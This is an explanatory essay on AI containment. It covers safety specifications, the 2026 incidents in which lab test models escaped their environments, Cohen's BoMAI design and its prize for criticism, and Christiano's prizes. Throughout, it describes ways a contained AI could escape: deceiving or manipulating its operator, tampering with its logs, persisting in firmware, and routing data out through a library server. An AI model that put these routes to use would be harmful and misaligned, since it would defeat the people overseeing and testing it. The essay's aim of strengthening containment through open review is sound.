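# Publishing AI containment designs for public review and paying people to find their flaws

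## AI containment designs and why outsiders must check them

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect outside a set boundary. It is used mainly in testing. Developers can learn some things about a new model only by running it, and the run itself can do harm if the model can enter other people's computers, alter the test records or leave a copy of itself on the hardware. A containment design is the plan for preventing this, and a safety specification is the document that sets out the plan. The specification states what the system must never do, how the design prevents it, and under which assumptions. One of those assumptions is the threat model, which describes who or what the design must withstand and what abilities and access they have.

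In AI containment, the threat is the program being tested, rather than an outsider trying to break in, as in most computer security. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) points out that the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may not be safe to run. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) concedes to sceptics such as the writer Vernor Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. It proposes using containment to hold an AI while its developers give it better properties, such as a willingness to let people correct it.

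### A contained system

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a new model repairs faulty software. It runs the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, on hardware with no internet connection. This setup forms a boundary around the model. Two permitted channels cross the boundary, one carrying a faulty program in and the other carrying the repaired program out. A monitor sits outside the boundary, where the model can neither read it nor change it. The monitor records the run and halts it if anything looks out of place, such as code running where none should be. Engineers call this kind of automatic check a tripwire. A human operator starts the test, reads the output, decides what to do with it and wipes the hardware before the next test.

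In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for an AI container. It should block every unintended channel, including radio interference from the hardware and deleted files that remain on a disk. It should protect the logs, so that a programmer who inspects the model sees its actual computation. Tripwires should work reliably, and the model should be unable to remove them. The same inputs should produce the same run, so that researchers can add instruments and study a fault. A secure reset should return the hardware to a clean state, and experiments that share hardware should be unable to signal to one another.

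The permitted channels need as much care as the blocked ones, because a clever enough system could hide a message in an image that the operator asked for. It could also persuade the operator to release it. In a role-playing experiment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked people playing the gatekeeper into letting him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues concluded that above some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should have no two-way conversation with anyone.

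Babcock and colleagues sorted containment mechanisms by how much they hinder researchers' work. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work. Heavy containment severely restricts it, for example by letting the AI answer only a handful of multiple-choice questions. A reviewer has to consider how much a safeguard hinders the work as well as how strong it is, because a researcher who finds it too irksome may break it to get the work done, as Babcock and colleagues warned in the later paper.

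### Two kinds of flaw

A design flaw is a fault in the plan or its assumptions, so it remains even if everyone carries out the plan perfectly. For example, a specification might rely only on an air gap, meaning that the computer has no physical link to any network. Even if technicians build this without mistakes, the model can still tamper with its test results, or write itself into the machine's firmware and survive a wipe. Both of the Babcock papers make this point. More careful cabling would not help, because the plan doesn't cover test logs or firmware.

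An implementation flaw is a fault in how somebody built or configured the planned system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real example from tests of the company's Claude models. The plan correctly called for test environments with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some of the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that ran the environments knew.

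The line between design flaws and build flaws is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic also wrote that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped to find the problem sooner. If a specification doesn't require such a check, the omission is a design flaw, even though the wrong setting is a build flaw.

### What the designer cannot see

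Like Anthropic's, test environments at OpenAI, Meta and Google failed to contain the models inside them in 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered the incident at Meta, and Sabin (2026) reported the one at Google in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

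At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page analysis of the incident, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. So the check came after the harm, and OpenAI chose its scope. Publishing the designs in advance would not necessarily have prevented the incident, since no one can spot a wrong setting on a machine by reading its specification. But there is an older and more general argument for having outsiders check designs before harm occurs.

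Schneier's law, named after the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, holds that anyone can devise a security system that they themselves cannot break. The writer Cory Doctorow named it in 2004, but Schneier, in *Schneier's Law*, quotes a similar remark Charles Babbage made in 1864, that everyone with even a slight acquaintance with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else could read. Schneier objects that people offer their failure to break their own cipher as proof that it is unbreakable, when it shows only the limit of their own ingenuity. The only proof he accepts is years of analysis by the best people in the field. He adds that the first thing to ask a designer is what they have broken themselves.

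The law applies quite strongly to containment. A designer tests the escapes he has thought of, which the plan already covers. If he has wrongly assumed that the operator will always follow the rules, he will probably make the same assumption in his tests.

Ordinary product testing cannot show that a containment design is secure. In *Security in the Real World*, a talk on evaluating security, Schneier explained that functional tests cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Safety engineers guard against random faults, whereas security engineers face an adversary who will repeatedly make the wrong thing fail at the wrong moment. He advised programmers to imagine that this adversary is inside the computer, which is a useful exercise for most software and the actual threat model for a containment design.

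A long run of uneventful tests also doesn't settle much about whether a containment design works. Babcock and colleagues expected that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably have an incentive to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is supposed to measure. If nothing has escaped in a hundred runs, the box may be strong, the model may never have tried to escape, or the logs may be wrong.

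### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Outsiders need to see a design to check it, but showing it to them could also help attackers. Cryptographers have dealt with this problem since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out his rules for military ciphers. Kerckhoffs's principle, as it is now known, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and clerks take bribes, so the enemy will learn how the cipher works sooner or later. The key is easy to change, but changing the cipher means replacing every machine and retraining everyone who uses one. *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, uses Schneier's word "brittle" for systems that rely on a secret design, because once an attacker discovers the secret, little or no protection remains and nobody can repair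 it.

The principle gives containment designers a good working rule, which is to assume the AI has read the specification. A boundary that works only if the AI doesn't know about it is a poor one because, as Babcock and colleagues noted, an AI that can run experiments may work out what its surroundings are.

But the principle fits containment badly in one respect. A cipher puts everything that must stay secret into one short key, and a containment design may have no equivalent. The operator's console will have passwords, but a model that finds a gap in the boundary doesn't need them. The useful secrets are spread across many details, such as where the tripwires are, what triggers them, which outputs get a second look and which operator gets tired towards the end of a shift. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, discussed the same problem in airline security, where dozens of facts about doors,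 screening rules and equipment settings all matter and can't be reduced to a key. He thought such systems were inherently fragile, and advised keeping as few secrets as possible and treating whatever must stay secret as part of the key.

By that standard, hiding the tripwires from the AI looks like the "security through obscurity" that cryptographers mock. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that keeping a secret from a contained AI is easier than keeping one in a product already released, because researchers control all the information the AI learns from. Their argument is much weaker now that developers train models on vast amounts of public text. A published design can end up in that text, which is a real drawback of publishing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the structure of the design and withhold the settings, provided that the author lists each withheld item and can change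 it easily.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system remain secure if its design is exposed, but it does not require anyone to publish the design. Schneier named two conditions that make publishing worthwhile in cryptography. Many people must be able and willing to evaluate the work, and other builders on the same side must be able to learn from the mistakes. Without these conditions, he wrote, publishing would have no benefit.

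Containment meets the second condition fairly well. Several companies ran into the same kind of trouble within months of each other, and each would have gained from knowing about the others' mistakes sooner. It is less clear that containment meets the first condition. Many people can attack a virtual machine, but far fewer have thought about what an AI might do to its own logs or its operator, and skilled people are not always willing to spend two weeks on a stranger's specification.

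Keeping a containment design secret has its own risks. Bellovin and Bush (2002) warned in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* that when people cannot discuss a weakness openly, attackers may in extreme cases know of it long before most defenders do. In containment, the most likely attacker is the AI itself, which spends all its working time inside the system and so has many chances to find weaknesses.

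### The 2017 guidelines

Drawing on Schneier's law, Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a system its own inventor cannot break is not good enough when the adversary may be smarter than any human. They asked for careful review by many independent experts and repeated rounds of revision. This takes years, and they wanted it to start early because there might be no second attempt after an escape. They also wanted developers to share prototypes for external evaluation, with source code and documentation that others could use.

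Their most useful contribution for a reviewer is a definition of soundness. A design is sound if people will eventually have confidence in it after enough independent review. It may need a few simple fixes, but it must be secure once they are made. Since almost any design will have faults, a reviewer should look at whether simple fixes can cure them, not at how many there are. For example, if a specification omits resetting the hardware, adding a paragraph and a procedure fixes the flaw. A design that depends entirely on an operator whom nobody could ever persuade can't be fixed with a small repair.

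The components of a containment system will have faults. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They recommended defence in depth, with several dissimilar layers so that a fault in one does not defeat the whole system, and detection systems that give the developers time to shut the AI down.

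The paper's view of AI capabilities is out of date. It allowed that AI "may still be decades away", and a year earlier its authors had judged that the research of the day needed only light containment. By 2026, Anthropic was routinely measuring how well its models find previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The paper's advice on review does not depend on its forecast, but there are no longer decades to act on that advice.

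### Open review and paid bounties

Open review is one of the two main ways to get competent outsiders to examine a containment design. The author publishes a fixed, dated text of the specification and invites criticism that other people can cite. The purpose is to find design flaws, such as an assumption that does not hold, an adversary missing from the threat model, or a step in the safety argument that does not follow. Reviewers need only the document, so they can start before anything is built, when changes are still easy to make.

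A bounty is a payment promised in advance for a valid report of a flaw. Bounties work best when a finder can demonstrate the flaw and a judge can confirm it, which usually means an implementation flaw in a running system. They also help with the weaker of Schneier's two conditions, because money can make able people willing to look for flaws. The closest idea in the early containment literature is Babcock and colleagues' proposal for red-team events, where a red team is a group authorised to attack a system or an argument to find its faults. A security researcher would take the AI's place in a mock-up of the container and see what they could do.

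People can also be paid to find flaws in a design. In a criticism prize, a judge awards money for the best arguments against the design. A design for a boxed AI carried such a prize in 2019. Arguments are harder to judge than software bugs, which can be demonstrated by crashing a machine or opening a connection, because the design's author and the critic may disagree about whether an argument succeeds.

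Public review and bounties cannot replace each other. Even a hundred careful readers of Anthropic's plans would have seen a line about having no internet access and moved on. And if a bounty on the air-gapped computer paid only for reaching the internet, every participant might fail, and the owner could feel reassured even though the model could still rewrite its own test results.

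## Two safety designs published with prizes for criticism

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, wrote the boxed-AI design that carried a prize for criticism in 2019, and later published it with Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter. Nobody could build it, because its algorithm would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. But it has the parts a reviewer would look for in any containment design: a physical boundary, an operator, a list of assumptions, and an argument that the system is safe if those assumptions hold. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, Cohen opened the argument to criticism before he let anyone cite it. A reader can therefore follow an objection from the original comment to the later version and see whether Cohen changed the design.

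### The sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) call the system BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. If such a program is capable enough, taking control of whatever hands out the reward will earn it more than doing the task. Cohen's idea was to make power over the outside world always come too late to earn the program any reward.

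BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and no connection to the outside. It can only print a limited amount of text on a screen for an operator sitting in the room. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

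The safety argument is that BoMAI picks its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode, and it can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, when all of that reward has already been given. So nothing it causes outside could increase that reward. The operator is there to judge work that no program can mark, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues do not count his presence as a safety measure.

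In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen explained to a commenter that a system that explored on its own would have to try everything, including killing everyone, to check whether doing so earned reward. The mentor takes over less and less often, and the authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

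The short argument has a gap. Power outside the room is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI has to learn this. It starts with a huge list of computer programs, called world-models, each a possible account of how actions lead to observations and rewards. Each model has a starting weight, its prior, and gains weight when it predicts well. BoMAI plans each episode with the heaviest model. In the correct model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in a rival model it is the number that the computer's memory ends up holding. The two models give the same rewards for every past episode as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so ordinary experience can't show which is correct. But a system that plans with the rival model would have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting something that alters the memory. Cohen admitted in the comments that it had taken him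 months to notice this model.

In early 2019, Cohen responded by giving slow models less weight. The rival model has to compute what happens outside after the episode, which the correct model can skip. To help argue that this extra computation would be wasted, Cohen also added an "amnesia antechamber", where the operator might forget the episode.

The argument rested on four assumptions:

- The true account of the world is on BoMAI's list.
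- A model that tracks later events outside does work that an equally accurate model can avoid. Cohen called this the Useless Computation Assumption.
- The prior does not favour contrived models, such as one that predicts well for years and then turns. This was the Natural Prior Assumption.
- Roughly, if people can describe a model as simulating some feature of the world, then it does simulate that feature, at least for the actions BoMAI takes.

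### The post and its prize rule

Cohen believed his result was correct, but he had no feedback from the forum yet. Until he got some, he didn't want to put the paper on arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication, because other people could cite it there and it would enter the academic record. He had submitted it to IJCAI, a large AI conference, but noted that he could still edit or withdraw it before printing.

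Cohen promised to pay commenters a guaranteed minimum, shared among them, by 1 April. This minimum rose by $15 with each comment until the 25th, when it reached its ceiling of $365. He divided the money by quality, so a comment often earned nothing. If one person found an error and another found a way round it, he expected to give both a similar prize. That clause is sensible to copy, because paying only for faults gives critics no financial reason to help fix them.

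Cohen organised the discussion into nine comment threads, with one for each assumption and one each for concerns with "the box", general concerns, minor concerns, positive feedback and additions to the prize pool. The layout showed critics where the argument might fail, and a thread with few comments would have shown Cohen which part critics had barely tested. Critics did not always keep to these divisions. The objection that won the most money began under Assumption 1, as a question about quantum physics, and turned out to threaten Assumption 3.

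The discussion ran to about 150 comments, many of them Cohen's own replies. He awarded eight prizes totaling $365 to four people: Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; David Krueger, another AI researcher; and a commenter called cousin_it.

| Prize | Winner | Objection | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | Wei Dai | A short program containing simulated aliens might predict the operator well, then turn on him | Partly conceded; open for early episodes |
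| $90 | Paul Christiano | The prior does not charge for work done in advance | Conceded; Cohen changed the prior |
| $40 | Wei Dai | The operator might carry harmful ideas out of the room | Open |
| $35 | Paul Christiano | Simulated aliens could turn a simple world-model into a fast approximation | Disputed |
| $20 | Wei Dai | The word "benign" claims too much | Cohen changed the title |
| $20 | Paul Christiano | BoMAI gives answers that look good, which may not be good | Acknowledged in the paper |
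| $20 | cousin_it | BoMAI might simulate beings that suffer | Conceded; no fix in the paper |
| $20 | David Krueger | Simulating the operator's thoughts could help to simulate the future | Cohen later dropped the assumption at issue |

### Christiano's precomputation objection

Christiano's first question was about the formula for Cohen's prior, which had two parts. One measured a model's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could write out its description. The other penalised slowness by multiplying a model's weight by β^ℓ, where β was a penalty factor between 0 and 1 and ℓ was the number of computation steps the model could use in an episode. Christiano asked whether anything penalised the time spent writing the description. Cohen said nothing did. He already suspected "some strange outcomes", because the program that writes the description would tend to do as much of the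 work as possible beforehand. He had kept the familiar formula because it made no difference in the limit, meaning after enough episodes.

Christiano then estimated the size of the penalty, assuming that the correct model needs at least 10¹⁵ steps to compute an episode, a cautious figure for a model that has to simulate a human. With β at 0.999, the penalty divides the model's weight by about e^(10¹²).

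Now compare a second model, which has the same physics plus an instruction to work out the predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and store them in a table. The table would be astronomically large, but this prior counts only the length of the program that writes it, which is just a little longer than the program for the physics alone. Once an episode starts, the model only has to look up the answer, so it also avoids most of the speed penalty.

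The table runs out after N episodes, so this trick needs a large N, and the program has to specify N. But some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, can be described in a few symbols. For the speed penalty to matter, describing N would have to take about 10¹² bits. Christiano calculated that this happens only once N exceeds BB(10¹²), where BB is the busy beaver function. It measures how long a program of a given size can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. BoMAI would have become extremely intelligent long before that many episodes.

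In practice, then, the penalty Cohen relied on to keep dangerous models out would do nothing during any period people care about. Christiano thought "consequentialists" would probably take over in the meantime. He meant models containing simulated agents with their own aims, which could predict accurately until they had enough weight to steer BoMAI.

Cohen replied that he remembered thinking about precomputation but hadn't noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. He put the chance that such agents would dominate at about one in five, called that very high for all practical purposes, and conceded the point. He also suggested a new prior that would penalize the time spent writing the description as well. His theorem still held, since it covered only what happens after enough episodes.

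The flaw was entirely in the design, so the precomputed table would have defeated even a perfect implementation of Cohen's formula. One reader with the right background found it with a clarifying question and a few lines of arithmetic, and Cohen paid $90.

### The simulated aliens

Dai won his $120 for a related objection. The world is quantum, and an ordinary computer takes exponentially long to simulate quantum physics, so the correct model would be hopelessly slow and BoMAI would have to rely on approximations for a long time. Cohen had vaguely remembered a much smaller slowdown, but Dai found three sources that contradicted this.

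Dai suggested that the shortest program for a good approximation might describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves and then, for its own reasons, works out how to predict the operator. He compared this to controlling a robot stranded on a distant planet. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way could be far longer.

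Cohen answered that such a model would be slower than its rivals, since it has to simulate the aliens, run their prediction method and carry out the betrayal. Dai replied that it could still be shorter. He argued that if the speed penalty is mild enough for BoMAI to learn the correct physics in a reasonable time, the difference in speed hardly matters and BoMAI would favor the shorter model. Christiano sided with Dai. After further discussion, Cohen granted that Dai might be "more or less right" about part of it, and began to think that his third assumption might hold only if the penalty is severe enough.

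Christiano also explained that the theorem allows the aliens to cause trouble only a finite number of times, because each time they make BoMAI do something odd, their model predicts wrongly and loses weight. Dai pointed out that a single such episode could be a disaster.

### What changed in 2019 and 2020

On 30 May 2019 Cohen announced that an updated version was on arXiv and that he was now comfortable with people citing it. In the new title he called the AI "unambitious" instead of "benign", his original term. Dai had objected that the system would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed that he could guarantee nothing about the operator. He still suspected that BoMAI would be benign for its entire lifetime, but he wanted the title to claim only what he had proved.

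He also made the Useless Computation Assumption slightly stronger. The old version was technically correct, but the design would be tricky to tune if only that weaker form held. He also replaced the prior, crediting Christiano's point about its behaviour before the limit. The new prior rated a model by the number of states in its Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer whose states are roughly the lines of its program. Cohen thought this made the Natural Prior Assumption easier to assess, and he renamed that assumption the No Grue Assumption, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

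The replacement had a known drawback. During the discussion, Cohen had considered something very close to counting states and argued against it, because it would favour machines that can run any program, which would defeat the purpose. He doesn't explain what became of this worry in his note on the May version, and someone who read only the paper might never have thought to ask about it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), published in February 2020 by AAAI, another major AI conference, replaced the second prior too. Cohen described the new one at the time as "totally different, and much better". It penalises memory instead of time. During an episode, a model may use only ℓ cells of working memory, and its weight shrinks in proportion to β^ℓ. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can therefore use less memory during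 the episode than one that tracks events outside.

This change made the amnesia antechamber unnecessary, along with the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions. Two numbered assumptions remained. The first is that the truth is on BoMAI's list. The second, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly reach an episode after which it always plans with a benign model. The proof doesn't establish when that will happen.

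They also looked for evidence. For ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, they compared the size of the task with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. Width generally grew with size, from 20 units for a task with two dimensions to 1,600 for one with 24. But another 24-dimensional task needed only 400 units, so width also depended on something other than size. They offer the comparison mainly to show that others could test the assumption, and don't claim to have settled it.

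A reviewer today should probably raise Christiano's objection again. It was about a machine with the work already built into its description, and about what happens before the limit, where the proof gives no protection. The published prior penalizes working memory, but a Turing machine can also store information in its rules. The paper leaves open how the prior weights the machine itself, because the proof doesn't depend on that weighting.

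The prizes are an imperfect guide to which comments mattered. Christiano had also argued that the theorem didn't need the antechamber, since any model that mispredicts loses weight anyway. Cohen disagreed at the time, and the comment isn't on the prize list, but a year later the design no longer included the antechamber. Cohen attributed this to the new prior, so Christiano's comment may not have influenced the change. Still, the published paper thanks both Christiano and Dai.

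No comment about the box won a prize, but the final paper has an appendix on how to build one. Cohen first sketched the design in the comments. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum between each layer and a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues still consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's. The original sketch had nothing to hold up the glass box. In the appendix, they add a solid support and consider vibrations passing through it the greatest difficulty. They also list their physical assumptions, such as that information can cross space in only four ways.

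### What stayed open

The most serious unanswered objections concern the operator. He is inside the boundary during the episode and leaves it afterwards, and BoMAI chooses all its output to get a high score from him.

BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing, and being correct helps it only as far as the operator can tell the difference. In one of Dai's examples, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if he does, BoMAI has reason to answer no, because if he leaves for hospital, the episode ends and so does the reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but argue that this isn't dangerous, so people can experiment until the answers improve. They suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and for the best case against it in the next. Dai had already pointed out that BoMAI would design that case to sound good too,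 so someone would have to ask for a case against it as well, and the tree of arguments would grow exponentially.

He also doubted that deception was harmless. BoMAI might convince the operator of a worldview in which it deserves full marks, and the operator might want to spread that view after leaving, even though BoMAI wasn't aiming for this. Cohen thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely if nothing was pushing towards it. If operators did come out changed, he said, the designers could add a second person to watch the first and end the episode at any sign of trouble.

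Dai replied that repeated repairs could make things worse. If some kinds of manipulation are catastrophic, a team that blocks each harmless kind and tries again is more likely to reach a catastrophic one than a team that abandons the design after its first failure. Cohen disagreed and invited others to weigh in. The question matters to anyone who runs a contained system, since most engineers would patch and retry.

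Another commenter argued that making the operator very hard to manipulate could weaken the containment. BoMAI has no reason to try anything harder while manipulating the operator is the easiest route to full reward, but if that route becomes hard enough, getting through the walls may be easier. Cohen replied that the walls would hold, because he believed he could show under known physics that no signal gets out. A critic in the box thread would not trust that argument against a superintelligent AI, which might understand physics better than its builders.

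Cohen and colleagues themselves add that BoMAI might threaten the operator with harm to the outside world unless he gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This assumes that the operator stays calm and thinks clearly, which the other objections put in doubt.

For the early episodes, the authors offer only informal reasons for optimism. In the draft, Cohen had written that everything seemed to be "conspiring to make the agent benign" for its whole lifetime. Dai called this misleading if simulated aliens could control BoMAI early on. Cohen agreed that it would be, but didn't believe they could. The sentence is still in the paper, with "unambitious" in place of "benign". The same three authors returned to the subject in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

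### Christiano's $10,000 for evidence of doom

A year before he criticised Cohen's design, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI safety was doomed. The approach, iterated amplification, is a training method, not a form of containment. A person answers hard questions by splitting them up and passing the pieces to AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to do what the person and the assistants did together, and the new AI becomes the assistant in the next round. Christiano hoped that the AI would become more capable with each round while remaining corrigible, or willing to accept correction.

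Entrants had until 20 April to post a link in the comments to any argument, research or evidence, including work they had already published. Christiano would choose one to three favourites by "some process", perhaps with help. He didn't promise that his decisions would be defensible, and warned that he wasn't trying to be fair, because he hadn't explained his ideas clearly enough for critics to refute them easily. He also expected not to have time to engage with most objections.

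He was much more precise about what he wanted. He already knew of many possible problems and listed half a dozen, but he had no reason to believe that any of them was unsolvable. The best entry would therefore raise a problem, try the natural fixes and show that they keep failing. He didn't expect a formal proof. When a commenter asked for examples, he pointed to earlier posts and comments that had changed his thinking, and noted that none of them used heavy mathematics.

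Christiano made three awards:

- Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and the discussion around it, about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.
- A commenter called eric_langlois received $3,000 for one of the two points in his comment.
- William_S received $2,000 for a clear account of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano classed this as clarification, not as a new observation.

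The $3,000 point concerned the safeguard of showing each assistant only a small piece of a question, which should make a malicious input less likely to corrupt any of them. Langlois argued that the assistants together could still form a general-purpose computer. An attacker might then supply a question that works as a program, and the system would run it even though no single assistant had seen anything wrong. He added, crediting William Saunders, that assistants who see so little may also be worse at noticing an attack. Langlois's other point won nothing, and another commenter thought it rested partly on a misunderstanding. It was reasonable of Christiano to pay for one point and not the other.

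Christiano reported that the process had helped him clarify his thinking and had shown him where clearer writing would help others engage with his research. When he announced the results, he didn't say that any entry had shown the approach to be doomed, or that he would change it. Ten thousand dollars is a lot to pay for that result, though it is useful to learn that critics can't follow the argument.

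### Paying for proposals instead

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded the year before, reversed these roles. Outsiders competed for a prize by proposing ways to elicit latent knowledge, meaning information an AI has but doesn't report, and the judges tried to refute each proposal by describing a case in which it would fail. In the centre's standard example, an AI guards a diamond and people watch the diamond through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI may have the information that the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. The centre wanted a training method that would make the AI answer truthfully.

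This arrangement makes judging easier. In a criticism prize, a design's author often has to decide whether someone else's attack on it succeeds, and has an obvious interest in the answer. When the judges attack the entrants' designs instead, they can show each entrant a concrete failure to examine and perhaps fix. But the judges find only the faults they can think of. Schneier's law implies that the public should be attacking the organisers' design, because the organisers are badly placed to see its flaws. A contest for proposals therefore suits a team that has a problem but no design yet, whereas a team with a finished specification needs critics.

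### What the money bought

Cohen paid about $46 for each winning comment, and Christiano about $3,300 for each winning entry. Critics in the cheaper contest found the more definite faults, probably because they had more to work with. Cohen gave them a formula and numbered assumptions, so they could show by calculation that the speed penalty failed. Christiano's research programme had many pieces missing, so his critics could only argue that some piece would be hard to supply. Both contests turned up only design flaws, as one would expect when nobody had built anything.

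Cohen also spent time responding to critics, which was a bigger commitment than the prize money. He answered nearly every objection, often at length, and rewrote the central formula twice. An author who can't spare that time may get a list of complaints and never learn which are right.

At least eight people besides Cohen joined his discussion, but Dai and Christiano won $325 of the $365 in prizes, none of it for finding a weakness in the walls. Dai alone won about half of the $365, and he also won half of Christiano's $10,000. A long comment section can therefore look like broad scrutiny when it depends mainly on two readers. These two also knew each other's arguments well and shared many of the same worries.

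Neither contest had a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of this criticism the money produced. Some critics would apparently have written anyway. One commenter on Christiano's post said he wasn't competing for the prize, because he was judging another one and didn't need the money, and then gave his objection. The arguments that Christiano held up as models were all older than his contest. But Dai told Cohen to count his first comment as anything from one to four, so Dai had at least noticed the rule. An organiser with two similar specifications could learn more by offering a prize on only one of them, chosen at random, and comparing the objections to each.

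## Writing a specification that reviewers can test

Christiano could refute Cohen's speed penalty in a few lines of arithmetic because Cohen had published the formula. A designer can make a containment design similarly easy to criticize by dividing its specification into eight parts: the boundary, the threat model, numbered claims, numbered assumptions, the argument from the assumptions to the claims, the existing evidence, the known weaknesses, and what would count as a violation. If a part is missing, some objections become impossible to make, or at least easy to dismiss.

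### The eight parts

The boundary is a list of what is inside the contained system, what is outside, and every channel between the two. In the software-repair test, the virtual machine is inside and the operator is outside. The author also has to decide which side less obvious things are on, such as the machine's firmware, the disk that holds the logs and the computer where the operator opens the output. Without a boundary, reviewers can't tell an escape from normal operation. They also can't spot a missing channel, because they have no list to compare with the equipment.

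The threat model describes what the adversary can do, what it knows, how long it has and who might help it. For a contained AI, the author should also state whether the model may have read the specification. An author who leaves this out can call almost any attack unrealistic, and reviewers can't prove otherwise. They also can't judge whether the red team in an earlier test was strong enough.

Each numbered claim states one thing the system will never do. The numbering keeps an author from answering an attack on claim 3 by defending claim 4. If the author promises only that the system is "secure", reviewers can't produce a counterexample, because no single event would contradict the promise.

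Assumptions are conditions that the claims depend on but the design doesn't ensure. One might be that the operator never runs the model's output on a connected computer. Cohen gave each of his assumptions its own comment thread. When an author leaves an assumption unstated, reviewers have to guess it before they can attack it, and the people who later run the system won't know they have to keep it true.

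The argument shows which assumptions and components each claim depends on. For example, if claim 1 depends on the firewall and assumptions 2 and 5, a reviewer who refutes assumption 5 has shown that claim 1 is no longer supported. Without the argument, reviewers can only attack the claims directly, and they usually can't do that until somebody has built the system.

Under existing evidence, the author lists the tests so far, who ran them, which version they tested, and the results, including failures. Otherwise reviewers can't tell which claims have been tested and which are only believed, and they may waste time repeating old tests.

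A list of known weaknesses lets reviewers check whether their objection is new before they write it up. They can also look for weaknesses that are tolerable individually but dangerous in combinations the author may never have considered.

Finally, the author has to define what counts as a violation, including whether one stray packet of data is enough or the failure has to be repeatable, who decides, and from which records. If the author leaves this open, reviewers can't know when they have succeeded. The argument over the definition then starts after somebody has found something, when the author has a strong incentive to define violations narrowly.

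### Rewriting one claim

"The agent cannot reach the internet" is a natural first attempt at a claim. (An agent is an AI that acts through software tools as well as answering in text.) Suppose the model that repairs software needs standard code libraries, so the laboratory connects its machine to a library server that stores copies of them. A firewall blocks everything else. The author could rewrite the claim like this:

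> Claim 1. From when the operator starts a run until they finish wiping the machine, the model cannot cause any data to pass from the test network to any other computer, except for the repaired program, which leaves through the output channel. The test network consists of the model's machine and the library server. The claim holds even if the model has read this specification and can run any program with an ordinary user's rights. To test the claim, a red team runs its own programs in the model's place for 48 hours while a separate device records all traffic between the model's machine and the library server. Any traffic other than library requests and downloads is a violation.

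This version specifies a boundary (the edge of the test network), an adversary (a well-informed model with an ordinary user's permissions), a time period and a test, and is much easier for reviewers to attack.

A reviewer might object that the recorder is in the wrong place. The library server is inside the boundary, so the claim is false if the model can send data out through it. If the server fetches missing libraries from the internet, the model can make it contact an outside computer by requesting one. The recorder, which sits between the two machines, would show only ordinary library requests. The claim could therefore be false even if the red team failed for the full 48 hours. The author should move the recorder to the outer edge of the network and find out what the server does when it lacks a library.

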